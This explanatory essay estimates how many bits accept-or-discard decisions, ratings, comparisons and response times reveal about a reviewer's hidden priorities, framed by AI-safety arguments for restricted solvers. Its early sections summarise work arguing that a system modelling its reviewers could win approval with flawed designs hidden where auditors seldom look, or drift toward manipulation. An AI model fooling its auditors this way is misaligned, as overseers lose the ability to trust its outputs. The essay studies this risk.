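# How Much Accepting or Discarding an AI's Output Reveals, Compared with Comparisons, Ratings and Edits

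## Why it matters how much a user's response reveals

People who use an AI system may keep or discard an output, pick the better of two, give a score, or correct mistakes. Each response carries some information about what the person wants. Reward learning, a branch of machine learning, tries to infer a person's goals from such behaviour, without being given a statement of them. Most designers want as much of this information as they can get. A smaller group of AI safety researchers would rather build systems that hold very little information about people, and they see these responses as an unwanted source of it. It helps both groups to know how much one response reveals.

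### An engineer and a footbridge

Take an AI system that designs footbridges. Twenty features describe each design, among them cheapness, width, stiffness underfoot, building time, looks, and how clear it leaves the river. Every feature has a score, and a higher score is better. An engineer reviews the designs and gives each feature a weight. These weights are the engineer's hidden priorities, hidden because the system does not have them at the start. The value of a design is the weighted sum of its scores:

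V = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₂₀x₂₀

The engineer also has an acceptance bar, and takes any design whose value is above it. Real engineers don't always trade off qualities this way, since no amount of beauty makes up for a deck that sways, but a weighted sum is about the simplest case in which the question has a numerical answer.

The system is meant to be a restricted solver, an AI system that solves problems in a technical domain without modelling its users. Suppose it proposes design A, a steel truss with one pier in the river and a deck 2.5 metres wide. The engineer can respond in four ways.

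- An accept-or-discard decision is a yes or no on one output, with no reason and no alternative. The engineer discards A.
- A comparison says which of two outputs is better. The engineer sees A next to B, a dearer timber arch with no pier, and picks B.
- A rating is a score for one output on a scale with more than two values. The engineer gives A two out of five.
- An edit is a changed version of the output, which the person returns. The engineer sends A back with the pier gone and the deck widened to 3.5 metres.

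The same opinion of A could lie behind all four responses, but they differ in how much of it they reveal. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 141 papers and sorted human feedback along nine dimensions, two of which separate these responses. One is whether the response concerns a single output, as a decision or rating does, or relates one output to another, as a comparison or edit does. The other is the number of possible answers, which is two for a decision or comparison, a handful for a rating, and practically unlimited for an edit.

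Metz and colleagues observe that commercial chat systems often allow only a thumbs up or down, or a choice between two answers. They add that a person who presses an optional button probably feels strongly, so the press means more than the same answer to a direct question. The footbridge engineer, however, must respond to every design, and the interface offers only one form of response at a time.

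### Why anyone would want a solver that knows little about people

Kumar and Garrabrant (2019), researchers at DeepMind and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, set out the case for such systems in a blog post, *Thoughts on Human Models*. A human model here is knowledge inside an AI system that lets it predict what people want, approve of or do. One of their examples is a machine-learning model that accurately predicts whether people approve of a described outcome. A long record of accept-or-discard decisions would be well suited to training such a model.

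Kumar and Garrabrant's main argument is about audits. They imagine a very capable AI system that designs the mass transit network for a new city. Its operators first run it on invented city data, then on stranger invented data, and each time the plans look reasonable and come with metrics and arguments in their favour. Kumar and Garrabrant think that whether the operators should now run it on the real city depends a good deal on whether the system contains a human model. If it doesn't, a plan that looks good probably is good, because the system had no other way to win the operators' approval. A system with a human model could also win approval with plans that suit the people who check them. The operators have only their own judgement to check with, so the check fails when a plan suits them but isn't good. The post compares this to a student who prepares for a test by studying past tests.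 The student's score still measures something, but as it rises it becomes a weaker measure of whether the student knows the material.

Giving a system information about people raises other worries too. Kumar and Garrabrant think a system that can predict people accurately is only a short step in design from one that manipulates them. Bugs can also do more harm. If a programming error reverses the sign of a system's objective, an objective about abstract puzzles is safer than one about human preferences, because the very worst outcomes require information about what people care about.

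Hubinger turned the idea into a training plan called STEM AI in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020). The plan trains a model purely on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and uses transparency tools to check that its computation stays within those subjects. Such a model should be much less able to trick people, but Hubinger acknowledges that a system that cannot think about people cannot help align other AI systems to them. LawZero's *The Scientist AI* describes a cautious design without this restriction, a predictive model intended to explain everything people observe, including human behaviour.

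### Bits, entropy and mutual information

The audit argument speaks of more and less information about people, and information theory supplies the units. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Entropy is the average number of bits needed to settle what is uncertain. For possibilities with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

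Suppose an observer knows that the engineer cares about one feature far more than the rest, and that it is equally likely to be cheapness, looks, stiffness or a clear river. Two well-chosen yes-or-no questions will always identify the feature, and the entropy is 2 bits. If office gossip leads the observer to give cheapness a 70% probability and each of the others 10%, the entropy drops to 1.36 bits, because there is less left to find out. For the full set of priorities, suppose each of the twenty weights has one of eight equally likely levels, independently of the others. Learning one weight then takes 3 bits, and learning all twenty takes 60.

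Mutual information is the reduction in uncertainty about one variable that comes from knowing another, and it is zero if the two are independent (Latham and Roudi, 2009, *Mutual information*). In the earlier example, the engineer's favourite feature is equally likely to be any of four. If the solver proposes a bridge that is excellent in everything except price, the engineer discards it if that feature is cheapness and accepts it otherwise. A discard has a one-in-four chance and identifies the favourite feature, which yields 2 bits. An acceptance leaves three candidates and 1.58 bits of uncertainty, so it yields only 0.42 bits. The average, weighted by the chance of each response, is 0.81 bits, which is the mutual information between the engineer's favourite feature and the engineer's response.

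Kumar and Garrabrant argue that when a system uses a human model, its outputs have higher mutual information with the human judgement that audits them. Some invented numbers for the footbridge show why this weakens the audit. Suppose 60 of every 100 designs are sound, and the engineer's review passes 90% of the sound ones and 20% of the unsound ones. Then 62 designs pass, of which 54 are sound, so approval raises the probability that a design is sound from 60% to 87%. Now suppose the solver contains a model of the engineer, and the flaws in its unsound designs fall where the engineer seldom looks, so that 80% of those designs pass. The engineer is as careful as before, but the review now passes 86 designs, of which the same 54 are sound, and approval raises the probability only to 63%. The mutual information between the verdict and the soundness of the bridge drops from 0.39 bits to about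 0.01.

A system with no model of humans can still end up fooling its reviewers. When the people testing a system find a flawed design, they reject it, debug the system and try again. Designs whose flaws are hard to see can escape rejection, so over many rounds this process favours systems that fool the reviewers. Kumar and Garrabrant call this outer-loop optimisation and argue that it is weaker than optimisation inside the system, mainly because it happens much less often. A team may work through a dozen versions in a year, while a solver with a model of the reviewer can test thousands of drafts against it before anyone sees a result. That seems right, though their post includes no measurements of either pressure. Outer-loop optimisation matters a good deal here because people make an accept-or-discard decision each time they reject a design between versions.

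They also concede that even tasks that look independent of people "leak at least a little information about their origins in human motivations". A transit network is for passengers, and puzzles carry traces of whoever set them. Footbridges have handrails at a certain height, so anyone who sees enough of them can work out roughly how tall the users are. This conflicts slightly with the post's advice that designers should decide early whether modelling people is a bad idea and, if it is, not do it at all. If every useful task leaks something, the designers of a restricted solver cannot quite follow that advice, and have to decide how much leakage to accept.

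### One model for four kinds of response

Counting the bits in a response takes a rule that links the engineer's priorities to the engineer's answers. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, proposed a rule that covers many forms of feedback at once. They treat every response as a choice from a set of possible answers. Sometimes the person sees the whole set, as with two bridges side by side. Sometimes the set is implicit: an engineer who returns an edit has passed over all the other edits that were possible. The person picks answer c with probability proportional to exp(β · V(c)), or in full

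P(c) = exp(β · V(c)) / Σ exp(β · V(c′))

where the sum runs over every answer c′ in the set. V(c) is the value, by the person's own priorities, of the outcome that the answer stands for. The number β says how reliably the person picks the better answer. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the best answer becomes nearly certain.

Jeon and colleagues justify the exponential by starting from Herbert Simon's idea that people satisfice, meaning they settle for an option that is good enough. They assume only that a person's choices fall short of the best one by a certain amount on average. Of all the probability rules that fit this assumption, the formula above has the highest entropy, which means it adds no further assumptions. A larger shortfall means a smaller β.

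For a comparison the formula applies directly, with the values of A and B as the two entries. An accept-or-discard decision takes a little more thought, because only one design is on the table. What does "discard" stand for? Jeon and colleagues face the same puzzle with rewards and punishments for robots. They point to evidence that people reward and punish a robot relative to what they expected of it, and so they let a punishment stand for the expected behaviour. In the footbridge case the natural counterpart is the acceptance bar, b. Accepting A is worth V(A), discarding it is worth b, and the formula becomes

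P(accept) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · (V(A) − b)))

An observer can treat an edit as a choice among all the changes the engineer might have made, or merely as a comparison in which the new version beats the old one. Jeon and colleagues' catalogue does not include ratings on a scale. One way to add them is to let each score stand for a level of quality and assume that the engineer tends to pick the score whose level is nearest to V(A). This stretches the model somewhat, because V(c) then measures how well a score fits instead of how good a bridge is.

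Given this rule, the observer updates by Bayes' theorem. The new probability of any set of priorities is proportional to its old probability times the probability that a person with those priorities would have given this answer. Suppose the engineer is equally likely to put low cost or looks first, and the solver proposes a cheap, plain truss. The truss lies one unit above the bar for an engineer who puts low cost first and one unit below it for one who puts looks first. With β = 1, the first engineer accepts with probability 0.73 and the second with 0.27. If the engineer accepts, the probability that they put low cost first rises from 50% to 73%, and the observer gains 0.16 bits. With a more consistent engineer, at β = 3, the same answer would raise it to 95% and give the observer 0.72 bits, more than four times as much information.

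An observer can combine several responses by multiplying their probabilities, provided that each response depends on the person's priorities and not on the other responses. Jeon and colleagues also use mutual information to decide which form of feedback a robot should ask for next, which they tried in small simulated worlds. The method can fail when the set of possible answers is implicit, because the observer has to guess the set, and a wrong guess leads to wrong conclusions about what the person wants. A person who is free to choose between discarding and editing also reveals something by that choice, which is why the footbridge interface offers only one form of feedback at a time.

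### Two claims about yes and no

A restricted solver is of little use unless somebody looks at its designs and accepts some of them, so accept-or-discard decisions are hard to avoid. One argument in their favour is that discarding a truss reveals so little about an engineer's twenty hidden priorities that the solver is no nearer to having a human model. The opposing argument is that many such decisions soon reveal enough to matter. An engineer who reviews forty designs each working day makes about ten thousand decisions a year, and an observer can combine them all using Bayes' rule. Both arguments could be right, since the first is about a single decision and the second is about the running total. Testing them requires finding out how many bits a decision yields, how quickly those bits add up, and how many a solver would need to predict what the engineer will approve.

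## What one yes or no reveals, and what a rating adds

An engineer's impression of a design is never exact. A poor drawing, a misread span or a bad morning can push it up or down. The simplest way to allow for this is to say that the engineer accepts design A when

V(A) + e > b

where V(A) and b are the design's value and the acceptance bar, as before, and e is a random error that changes from one occasion to the next. If the errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the chance of acceptance is

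P(accept) = Φ((V(A) − b) / σ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Baraniuk, Foucart and colleagues (2014), in *Exponential decay of reconstruction error from binary measurements of sparse signals*, point out that a noisy reading cut off at a threshold is the same thing as a standard regression model for yes-or-no data. Normal errors give probit regression. Errors with a logistic distribution give logistic regression, which is the acceptance formula that follows from Jeon and colleagues' rule. The two curves have almost the same shape, and the normal one makes the sums easier.

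### The ceiling on one answer

To find how much an answer reveals about the engineer's priorities, take the entropy of the answer and subtract whatever would remain for someone who already knew those priorities. The remainder cannot be negative, so one answer never carries more than its own entropy. If the observer expects the engineer to accept with probability p, the entropy formula puts that ceiling at

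H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

| Chance of acceptance | Ceiling per decision, on average | Surprise of an acceptance | Surprise of a discard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| 10% | 0.47 bits | 3.3 bits | 0.15 bits |
| 1% | 0.08 bits | 6.6 bits | 0.014 bits |

At a 30% acceptance rate the ceiling is still 0.88 bits, so it makes little difference whether the engineer accepts a third of the designs or half. The ceiling falls steeply only when one answer becomes nearly certain. If the observer can partly tell good designs from bad ones in advance, each answer is easier to guess, so the average ceiling is lower than the overall acceptance rate suggests.

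When one design in a hundred passes, the engineer's decisions reveal about 0.08 bits each on average. The acceptance carries 6.6 bits, as the third column of the table shows, and the ninety-nine discards carry 0.014 bits each, so the whole batch comes to about 8.1 bits. The acceptance accounts for about four fifths of that total, but quoting 6.6 bits as the amount each decision reveals would make the rate about eighty times too high. The hidden priorities in the footbridge example held 60 bits. At 6.6 bits a decision, ten designs would be enough to determine them, whereas the correct ceiling of 0.08 bits implies more than seven hundred.

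### Random mistakes

Now suppose that one answer in five is wrong at random, perhaps because the engineer clicks the wrong button or confuses two drawings. Someone who knew the correct answer would still have H(0.2) = 0.72 bits of uncertainty about the logged one. The logged answer therefore gives at most 1 − 0.72 = 0.28 bits of information about the correct answer, and only gives that much when acceptances and discards are equally common.

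Mistakes remove an even larger share of the information when acceptances are rare. If the engineer would accept 10% of designs when making no mistakes, the same error rate cuts the information from 0.47 bits to 0.10. At 1%, it falls from 0.08 bits to 0.012. The logged acceptance rate would then be about 21%, nearly all of it due to error, and putting that rate into the formula for H(p) would give an upper limit of 0.73 bits, about sixty times the true figure.

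One in five is a little high for simple choices about money. In *Revealed strength of preference*, Konovalov and Krajbich (2019) fitted a preference model to each person in several experiments on gambles, delayed payments and the division of money. On average, people went against their own fitted preferences in 6% to 17% of choices, depending on the task. Judging a footbridge with twenty features is presumably harder than choosing between $25 today and $40 next month.

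### The bar is hidden too

So far we have assumed that the observer knows the engineer's bar for accepting a design. In practice, the observer knows neither the bar nor the engineer's priorities. The chance of acceptance depends only on the gap between the design's value, V(A), and the bar, b, so raising both by the same amount leaves it unchanged. A discard may mean that the design is bad, that the engineer is strict, or that the engineer had no time to look.

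Suppose the truss is worth either 4 or 6 to the engineer, with equal probability, and the engineer makes no mistakes. If the observer knows that the bar is at 5, the answer reveals the truss's value and carries 1 bit. If the bar could equally well be at 5 or 7, the engineer accepts only when the truss is worth 6 and the bar is at 5. A discard then raises the probability that the truss is worth 4 from a half to only two thirds. On average, the answer carries only 0.31 bits about the truss's value, and some of its remaining information is about the bar.

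If the bar is back at 5, where the observer can see it, but the engineer lacks time and discards one design in five unread, the information drops from 1 bit to 0.61. An acceptance still proves that the truss is worth 6, but a discard no longer proves anything. Online selling has the same problem. eBay lets buyers make an offer below the list price, and it automatically rejects the offer if the seller does not reply within 48 hours. Cotet, Zhao and Krajbich (2025), in *Deliberation during online bargaining reveals strategic information*, found expired offers in 22% of the exchanges they examined, and removed them before studying how sellers decide. An observer who counted them as refusals would have misjudged many sellers' prices.

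An observer who sees many decisions can partly separate a reviewer's bar for accepting a design from the reviewer's priorities, as long as the bar stays the same while the designs vary. But a reviewer may well become less strict as a deadline approaches.

### A rating as a finer reading of the same judgement

In this model, a rating is based on the same impression as a yes or no, V(A) + e. A yes or no records which side of one cut-off the impression falls on, while a ten-point scale records which of ten intervals it falls in. This raises the most information one response can give from 1 bit to log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits. The engineer would reach that maximum only by using all ten scores equally often and never making an error.

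Errors take away most of that. Suppose that, as far as the observer can tell, the value of the next design follows a normal distribution, and that the engineer's error follows another with the same standard deviation σ. Since the observer can see the design, the value is uncertain only because the priorities are, and any information about one is information about the other. Let the engineer report the impression as an exact number with no rounding at all. The entropy of a normal variable with variance s² is ½ log₂(2πe·s²). The impression has variance 2σ², and for someone who knew the value of the design it would have variance σ². The mutual information is the difference:

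½ log₂(2πe · 2σ²) − ½ log₂(2πe · σ²) = ½ log₂ 2 = 0.5 bits

So an unrounded rating carries half a bit, and rounding it to ten or a hundred points can only lose information. A ten-point rating therefore carries at most half a bit, less than a sixth of the 3.32 bits that ten points could carry.

For the yes or no, place the bar at the median, so that the engineer accepts half of all designs and the answer has an entropy of 1 bit. The next step is to find how much of that bit is mere error. A design z standard deviations above the bar has an acceptance chance of Φ(z), and z itself follows a standard normal distribution. A normal variable put through its own Φ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so every acceptance chance is equally likely. The average remaining entropy is therefore the area under the binary entropy curve:

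∫₀¹ H(p) dp = 1 / (2 ln 2) = 0.72 bits

That leaves 1 − 0.72 = 0.28 bits for the yes or no, so one well-placed cut-off keeps a little over half of the 0.5 bits that a perfect rating would give. (The match with the 0.28 bits for one random mistake in five is a coincidence.)

In this example, a quarter of the answers contradict the design's true value. If those mistakes were spread at random, each answer would carry only 0.19 bits of information. It carries more because the mistakes occur mostly on borderline designs, so a discard is still strong evidence that a design is not excellent.

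A rating adds the most information over a yes or no when the reviewer judges consistently. When the reviewer's error is a third as large as the spread in value, a rating carries 1.66 bits and a yes or no carries 0.67. When the error is three times as large as the spread, a rating carries 0.08 bits and a yes or no 0.05. A rating still leaves the reviewer's standard hidden, because one engineer's 2 out of 5 may be another's 3.

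### Where the bar sits

A yes or no carries 0.28 bits when the bar is at the median. If the spread and the error stay equal but the bar rises until the engineer accepts only 10% of designs, a yes or no carries 0.14 bits, and at 1% it carries 0.03. The unrounded rating carries 0.5 bits in every case because it doesn't depend on the bar.

Fisher information makes the effect clearer, because it applies to one design with a definite value and not to an average over many. It measures how precisely an observation pins down an unknown number. If each of n independent observations has Fisher information J, the best estimate has a variance of about 1/(nJ). Averaging n ratings of the same design gives a variance of σ²/n, so a rating has J = 1/σ². With n yes-or-no answers, the observer has to work from the fraction of acceptances, which has a variance of P(1 − P)/n. A small change in the value of the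 design moves P by φ(d)/σ times that change, where φ is the height of the normal curve and d is the distance from the true value to the bar, in units of σ. Dividing by the square of that slope turns the error in P into an error in the value, and the Fisher information of a yes or no, as a share of a rating's, comes out as

φ(d)² / [Φ(d)(1 − Φ(d))]

| Distance from the bar, d | Chance of the less likely answer | Share of a rating's information | Answers needed to match one rating |
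|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.64 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 16% | 0.44 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 0.13 | 7.6 |
| 3 | 0.13% | 0.015 | 69 |

The top entry is exactly 2/π. Kipnis and Duchi proved in *Mean Estimation from One-Bit Measurements* (2019) that no method does better when each normal observation must be reduced to one bit before the next arrives. One of their applications is a firm that wants its clients' average income but, for privacy, asks each client only a yes-or-no question. If the firm keeps a poor threshold, it wastes most of its answers. But it needs to correct the threshold only once. It can use an early batch of answers to estimate the average, move the threshold there, and get the full 2/π from nearly everyone else. A footbridge solver cannot move the engineer's bar, but it could get the same benefit by proposing designs close to it.

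Adding points to the scale matters much less than where the bar is placed. With the best cut-offs, a two-score scale keeps 0.64 of the information in a perfect rating, rising to 0.81 with three scores, 0.92 with five and 0.98 with ten. *Optimal Scalar Quantization for Parameter Estimation*, a 2013 article on rounded measurements, gives the general rule that the loss shrinks with the square of the number of intervals. Going from the best yes or no to a perfect rating multiplies the information by 1.57, while moving the bar three units of error away from the design divides it by 44.

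The 2013 article also notes that the best cut-offs depend on the value the observer is trying to find. This is the strongest practical argument for a scale, since the main benefit of a coarse scale is that it protects against a badly placed cut-off. A yes or no has one cut-off, which may be in the wrong place, while a rating has several, one of which is likely to be near the design. If the cut-offs are two units of error apart, a rating keeps about 75% of the information wherever on the scale the design falls.

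### What comes along with the answer

An interface that stores an engineer's yes or no on a drawing usually also stores when the drawing appeared and when the engineer clicked, and often what the engineer did in between.

Psychologists have a standard account of why the delay should matter, the drift-diffusion model. A person gathers evidence in small noisy steps until the running total reaches +a, and they accept, or −a, and they discard. The average drift is the margin r = V(A) − b, so a design far from the bar gets a quick answer and a close call gets a slow one. The chance of acceptance is 1/(1 + exp(−2ar)), the same S-shaped curve as before. The margin itself follows from two averages that an observer can measure:

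r = a · (share accepted − share discarded) / average decision time

If a = 1 and two designs lie 2 and 4 units below the bar, the engineer discards the first 98.2% of the time and the second 99.97%. An observer would need many answers to tell the designs apart. But the average decision takes 0.48 units of time for the first and 0.25 for the second.

The timing of a decision adds most when the yes or no alone reveals very little. Under this model, the Fisher information about the margin is 4a²P(1 − P) for the decision alone, and equals the average decision time for the decision and its timing together. For a design exactly at the bar, the two amounts are equal, so timing adds nothing. Two units from the bar they are 0.07 and 0.48, and three units away they are 0.01 and 0.33.

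*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of an online shop whose customers can buy a product or skip it. Most people skip nearly everything, so their choices hardly vary, but a slow skip suggests that the customer was tempted. In simulations based on three sets of human choices, the paper's method identified a person's favourite option more reliably when it used decision times as well as choices. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis, 2025) proves that the error of a choice-only estimate grows exponentially with the strength of the preferences, and that using decision times reduces this to polynomial growth. Both papers' tests assume the diffusion model, so they don't show how closely real people follow it. Li and colleagues fitted the model to real people and then simulated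 their answers, and Sawarni and colleagues used it to generate the decision times for their image comparisons.

Experiments with people show a weaker but still definite signal. Konovalov and Krajbich offered 61 people the same first gamble, an even chance of winning $12 or losing $7.50, and 44 turned it down. Those who refused faster tended to be more averse to losses over all thirty choices, with a rank correlation of 0.43. By a rough conversion, the timing of that one answer gives about 0.15 bits of information. In other tasks, the researchers looked only at people who had given the same popular answer to a handful of questions, and the correlations ran from 0.50 to 0.84. People also took longer over choices they later reversed. When they saw the same gamble twice, the median time for the first choice was 2.36 seconds if they later reversed it and 1.4 seconds if they repeated it.

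These were quick decisions in a laboratory. The eBay study is closer to the engineer's situation, since a seller accepts or rejects one offer at a time and may take hours to decide. Cotet and colleagues analysed about a million exchanges. As offers rose from 20% to 100% of the list price, the median time to accept fell from 2 hours to 0.8. As offers rose from 0% to 70%, the median time to reject rose from 1.3 hours to 1.8. Sellers who slowly rejected a first offer were also more likely to accept the buyer's second. The researchers then made 3,586 offers of their own on trading cards and found effects of nearly the same size, although the effect on rejection times was not statistically significant.

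A pattern found across a million exchanges can be of little use for any one person. Among sellers with at least fifty acceptances or rejections, 69% were quicker to accept better offers, but only 53% were slower to reject them. If engineers resemble eBay sellers, the timing of a discard would be weak evidence about any one of them. A long pause may also come from a complicated drawing, a phone call or careful thought. In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Metz and colleagues (2025) describe response times as an often noisy and confounded sign of preference strength, and they designed their method to account for this. People can also deliberately answer faster or slower. In a separate bargaining study, *Decision Times Reveal Private Information in Strategic Settings*, Konovalov and Krajbich point out that buyers have a reason to do so once sellers start to draw conclusions from their delays.

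Timing can also help when the log mixes several people, such as a whole office reviewing footbridges under one login. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, show that when anonymous comparisons come from people with different preferences, the usual method can get the average preference wrong, however much data there is. Adding response times fixes this, even if each person answers only once, provided everyone needs the same amount of evidence before deciding.

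People give some evidence of their preferences even when they don't answer. Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, recorded mouse movements and webcam estimates of gaze while people questioned chatbots. Their models correctly guessed which of two replies a person preferred 55% of the time from the text alone, and 64% of the time with the mouse and gaze data. The mouse data contributed more than the gaze data. For an evenly split choice, the information gained rises from under 0.01 bits to about 0.06. That is still far less than a deliberate answer carries, but mouse data can be collected from nearly everyone at a computer, while Chang and colleagues cite an estimate that only 1% to 3% of users ever press a thumbs up or down.

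The number of retries often adds no information. If the engineer asks for new designs until one is good enough, the count is just the total of the discards already in a full log. The count matters when the log is supposed to hold only the accepted design. At an acceptance rate of 10%, it has an entropy of 4.7 bits, the same as the ten accept-or-discard decisions needed on average. Deleting the discarded designs but keeping the count would therefore remove less information than it seems to.

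A record of which parts the engineer kept can hold far more information than a single yes or no. Suppose the engineer can keep or drop a bridge's deck, piers, railings, lighting and approach ramps separately. There are then 32 possible answers, which raises the maximum from 1 bit to 5. Each verdict is also about a different part, so a finer overall score cannot replace them. *Information-Theoretic Lower Bounds for Bit-Constrained Stochastic Optimization* (2026) includes a similar calculation, in which one-bit readings of separate quantities each add 2/π of a full reading's Fisher information, while ever finer readings of a single quantity never exceed one full reading. Two well-placed verdicts on two parts of a bridge can therefore hold more information than a perfect score for the whole.

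## Comparisons and the theory of dueling bandits

Suppose the engineer sees the steel truss, design A, next to the timber arch, design B, and picks the arch. Like an accept-or-discard decision, this choice has two possible outcomes, so it can carry at most 1 bit. But the engineer is now judging the truss against another design, which the observer can see, rather than against a hidden acceptance bar.

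### The Thurstone and Bradley-Terry models

The psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed the older of the two standard models in 1927. Each design makes an impression equal to its value plus a random error, and the person picks the design that makes the better impression. If the errors are independent and normal, each with standard deviation σ, their difference has standard deviation √2·σ, and

P(A beats B) = Φ((V(A) − V(B)) / (√2·σ))

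The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry gave their name to a 1952 model that uses the logistic curve instead:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · (V(A) − V(B))))

Jeon and colleagues' rule gives the same formula when the set of possible answers contains only two designs. In *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015) treat both models as part of one family in which A's chance of winning depends only on the difference between the two values. Adding the same amount to every design's value would leave these chances unchanged, so comparisons determine the values only up to a common shift. Shah and colleagues therefore set the sum of the values to zero.

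### The bar cancels

Let x be the list of a design's twenty scores, w the list of the engineer's weights, and w·x the weighted sum, which is the design's value. In the logistic model, the logarithm of the odds is

β · (w·x − b) for accepting a design, and

β · w·(x₁ − x₂) for picking the first of two designs over the second.

An acceptance is evidence about all twenty weights and the bar b, mixed together. The second expression contains neither the bar nor any feature on which the designs score equally. If the truss and the arch both have a deck 2.5 metres wide, the engineer's choice between them reveals nothing about how much the engineer cares about width.

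Comparisons alone cannot show whether a design is good enough to use. An engineer who would build either of two bridges and one who would build neither can give the same answers, however many designs they compare. Predicting approval therefore requires separate information about how good a design must be for the engineer to approve it.

Two acceptances don't show which bridge the engineer likes better, but a long log of decisions can. Subtracting the log odds of accepting one design from the log odds of accepting another also cancels the bar, as long as it was the same for both. If the bar moves from day to day, the observer can no longer compare Monday's decisions with Friday's, a problem that direct comparisons between designs don't have.

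### How many bits a comparison carries

The previous section found that a yes or no carries 0.28 bits when the bar is at the median and the engineer's error is as large as the spread in value. A comparison of two random designs also carries 0.28 bits if their values are independent as far as the observer can tell and the engineer's errors on them are independent. The difference in value then has twice the variance of a single value, and the difference in error has twice the variance of a single error, so the ratio between them is the same as before.

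The figure changes if the two designs, or the two errors, have something in common.

- Suppose half the variance in value is common to both designs, perhaps because both are steel trusses. The difference between them shrinks while the errors stay the same, and the comparison carries 0.17 bits.
- Suppose instead that half the variance in the errors is common to both, because a bad mood or a poor screen makes both drawings look worse. This part cancels, and the comparison carries 0.41 bits.

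In Shah and colleagues' experiments, direct comparisons contained fewer errors than comparisons worked out from people's scores in six of seven tasks. This suggests that comparing is usually less noisy than scoring, though it could be noisier for the engineer, who has to keep two drawings in mind.

One clear advantage of a comparison is that two random designs are equally likely to win, however strict the engineer is. The table is based on independent errors and an observer who knows the engineer's bar for accepting a design, which favours yes-or-no answers.

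| Share of designs the engineer accepts | One yes or no | A yes or no on each of two designs | One comparison of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.28 bits | 0.56 bits | 0.28 bits |
| 10% | 0.14 bits | 0.28 bits | 0.28 bits |
| 1% | 0.03 bits | 0.06 bits | 0.28 bits |

The third column is there because a comparison requires two drawings. For an engineer who accepts half of all designs, separate verdicts on two drawings reveal twice as much as a comparison of them. At a 10% acceptance rate the two methods reveal the same amount, and below that the comparison reveals more. Its advantage shrinks as the observer learns the engineer's priorities and can predict more of the winners, unless the solver keeps choosing closely matched pairs.

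Fisher information gives a similar result for the gap in value between two particular designs that are nearly equal. If both are close to the bar, one accept-or-discard decision on each reveals as much about the gap as one comparison. If both are two units of error below the bar, matching one comparison takes about five decisions on each.

The choice of pairs also matters. Shah and colleagues proved that, for d designs and n comparisons, the total squared error of the best estimate is of order d²/n if the pairs are well chosen. Comparing every design with every other achieves this, and so does comparing each one with a single standard design. A chain, in which each design is compared only with its neighbors, has an error of order d³/n or more, because relating the first design to the last means adding up the errors of all the comparisons between them. Comparing every footbridge with one standard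 truss is in effect a yes-or-no judgment with a threshold that the observer can see. Numerical scores also give an error of order d²/n, so in this setting scores and well-chosen comparisons differ only by a constant factor.

### Learning from duels alone

Computer scientists have studied a similar question about learning by trial and error. In the classic bandit problem, named after slot machines, a learner with K options tries one in each of T rounds and sees a numerical reward. Its regret is the total reward it loses by not choosing the best option in every round. In a dueling bandit problem, the learner picks two options in each round and finds out only which one won.

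*Reducing Dueling Bandits to Cardinal Bandits* (Ailon, Karnin and Joachims, 2014) gives every design a value between 0 and 1. The regret for a round is the best value minus the average value of the two designs shown. If the best bridge is worth 0.8 and the solver shows it next to one worth 0.6, the regret is 0.1. The solver has no regret only when it shows the best design against itself, and it learns nothing from that comparison.

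Ailon and colleagues showed how to turn an algorithm for the classic problem into one for duels. Their proofs assume a linear link, in which a design worth v beats one worth u with probability (1 + v − u)/2. Their simplest method is called Doubler.

1. It divides time into epochs of 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on rounds.
2. In each round it draws the left-hand design at random from a list that stays fixed for the whole epoch. The first list holds one arbitrary design.
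3. A classic bandit algorithm, which starts afresh in every epoch, picks the right-hand design. It gets a reward of 1 if that design wins and 0 if it loses.
4. When the epoch ends, the right-hand designs from that epoch become the left-hand list for the next.

This works because the list is fixed throughout the epoch. If the designs on it are worth 0.5 on average, a right-hand design worth 0.8 has a 65% chance of winning in every round, and one worth 0.6 has a 55% chance. The classic algorithm is therefore solving an ordinary bandit problem in which the designs keep their true order and every gap is half its true size. If the left-hand side were learning at the same time, a design's chance of winning would drift and the classic guarantees would no longer apply.

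Let B(n) be the classic algorithm's maximum regret over n rounds. In an epoch of n rounds, the right-hand side adds at most B(n) to the total regret. The left-hand side replays the choices from the previous epoch, which had half as many rounds and a regret of at most B(n/2), so it adds at most 2B(n/2). Each epoch's bound therefore counts three times, once on the right and twice on the left of the next epoch, and the total regret is at most about 3 · (B(2) + B(4) + B(8) + …).

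If B(n) grows like √n, the last few epochs account for most of this sum, and regret with duels is only a constant factor higher than with numerical rewards. If B(n) grows like log n, as it can when the best design is clearly ahead, all the epochs add comparable amounts and the total grows like (log T)². Ailon and colleagues remove the extra factor of log T with a second method, MultiSBM, which runs a separate bandit algorithm for each possible left-hand design. A third method, Sparring, lets two bandit algorithms play against each other. It had the lowest regret in all their simulations, but they could not prove a bound for it in this setting.

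### The limit no algorithm can beat

A reduction in the opposite direction shows that duels cannot be easier than numerical rewards. Any dueling algorithm can be used to play the classic game. For each duel the algorithm selects, the player tries both options, uses their rewards to draw a winner according to the link, and reports only the winner to the algorithm. The classic regret is then at most twice the dueling regret. Every classic algorithm has a worst-case regret of at least order √(KT), so every dueling algorithm does too. Ailon and colleagues sketch this argument in a few lines, and Gajane, Urvoy and Clérot (2015) write it out in *A Relative Exponential Weighing Algorithm for Adversarial Utility-based Dueling Bandits*.

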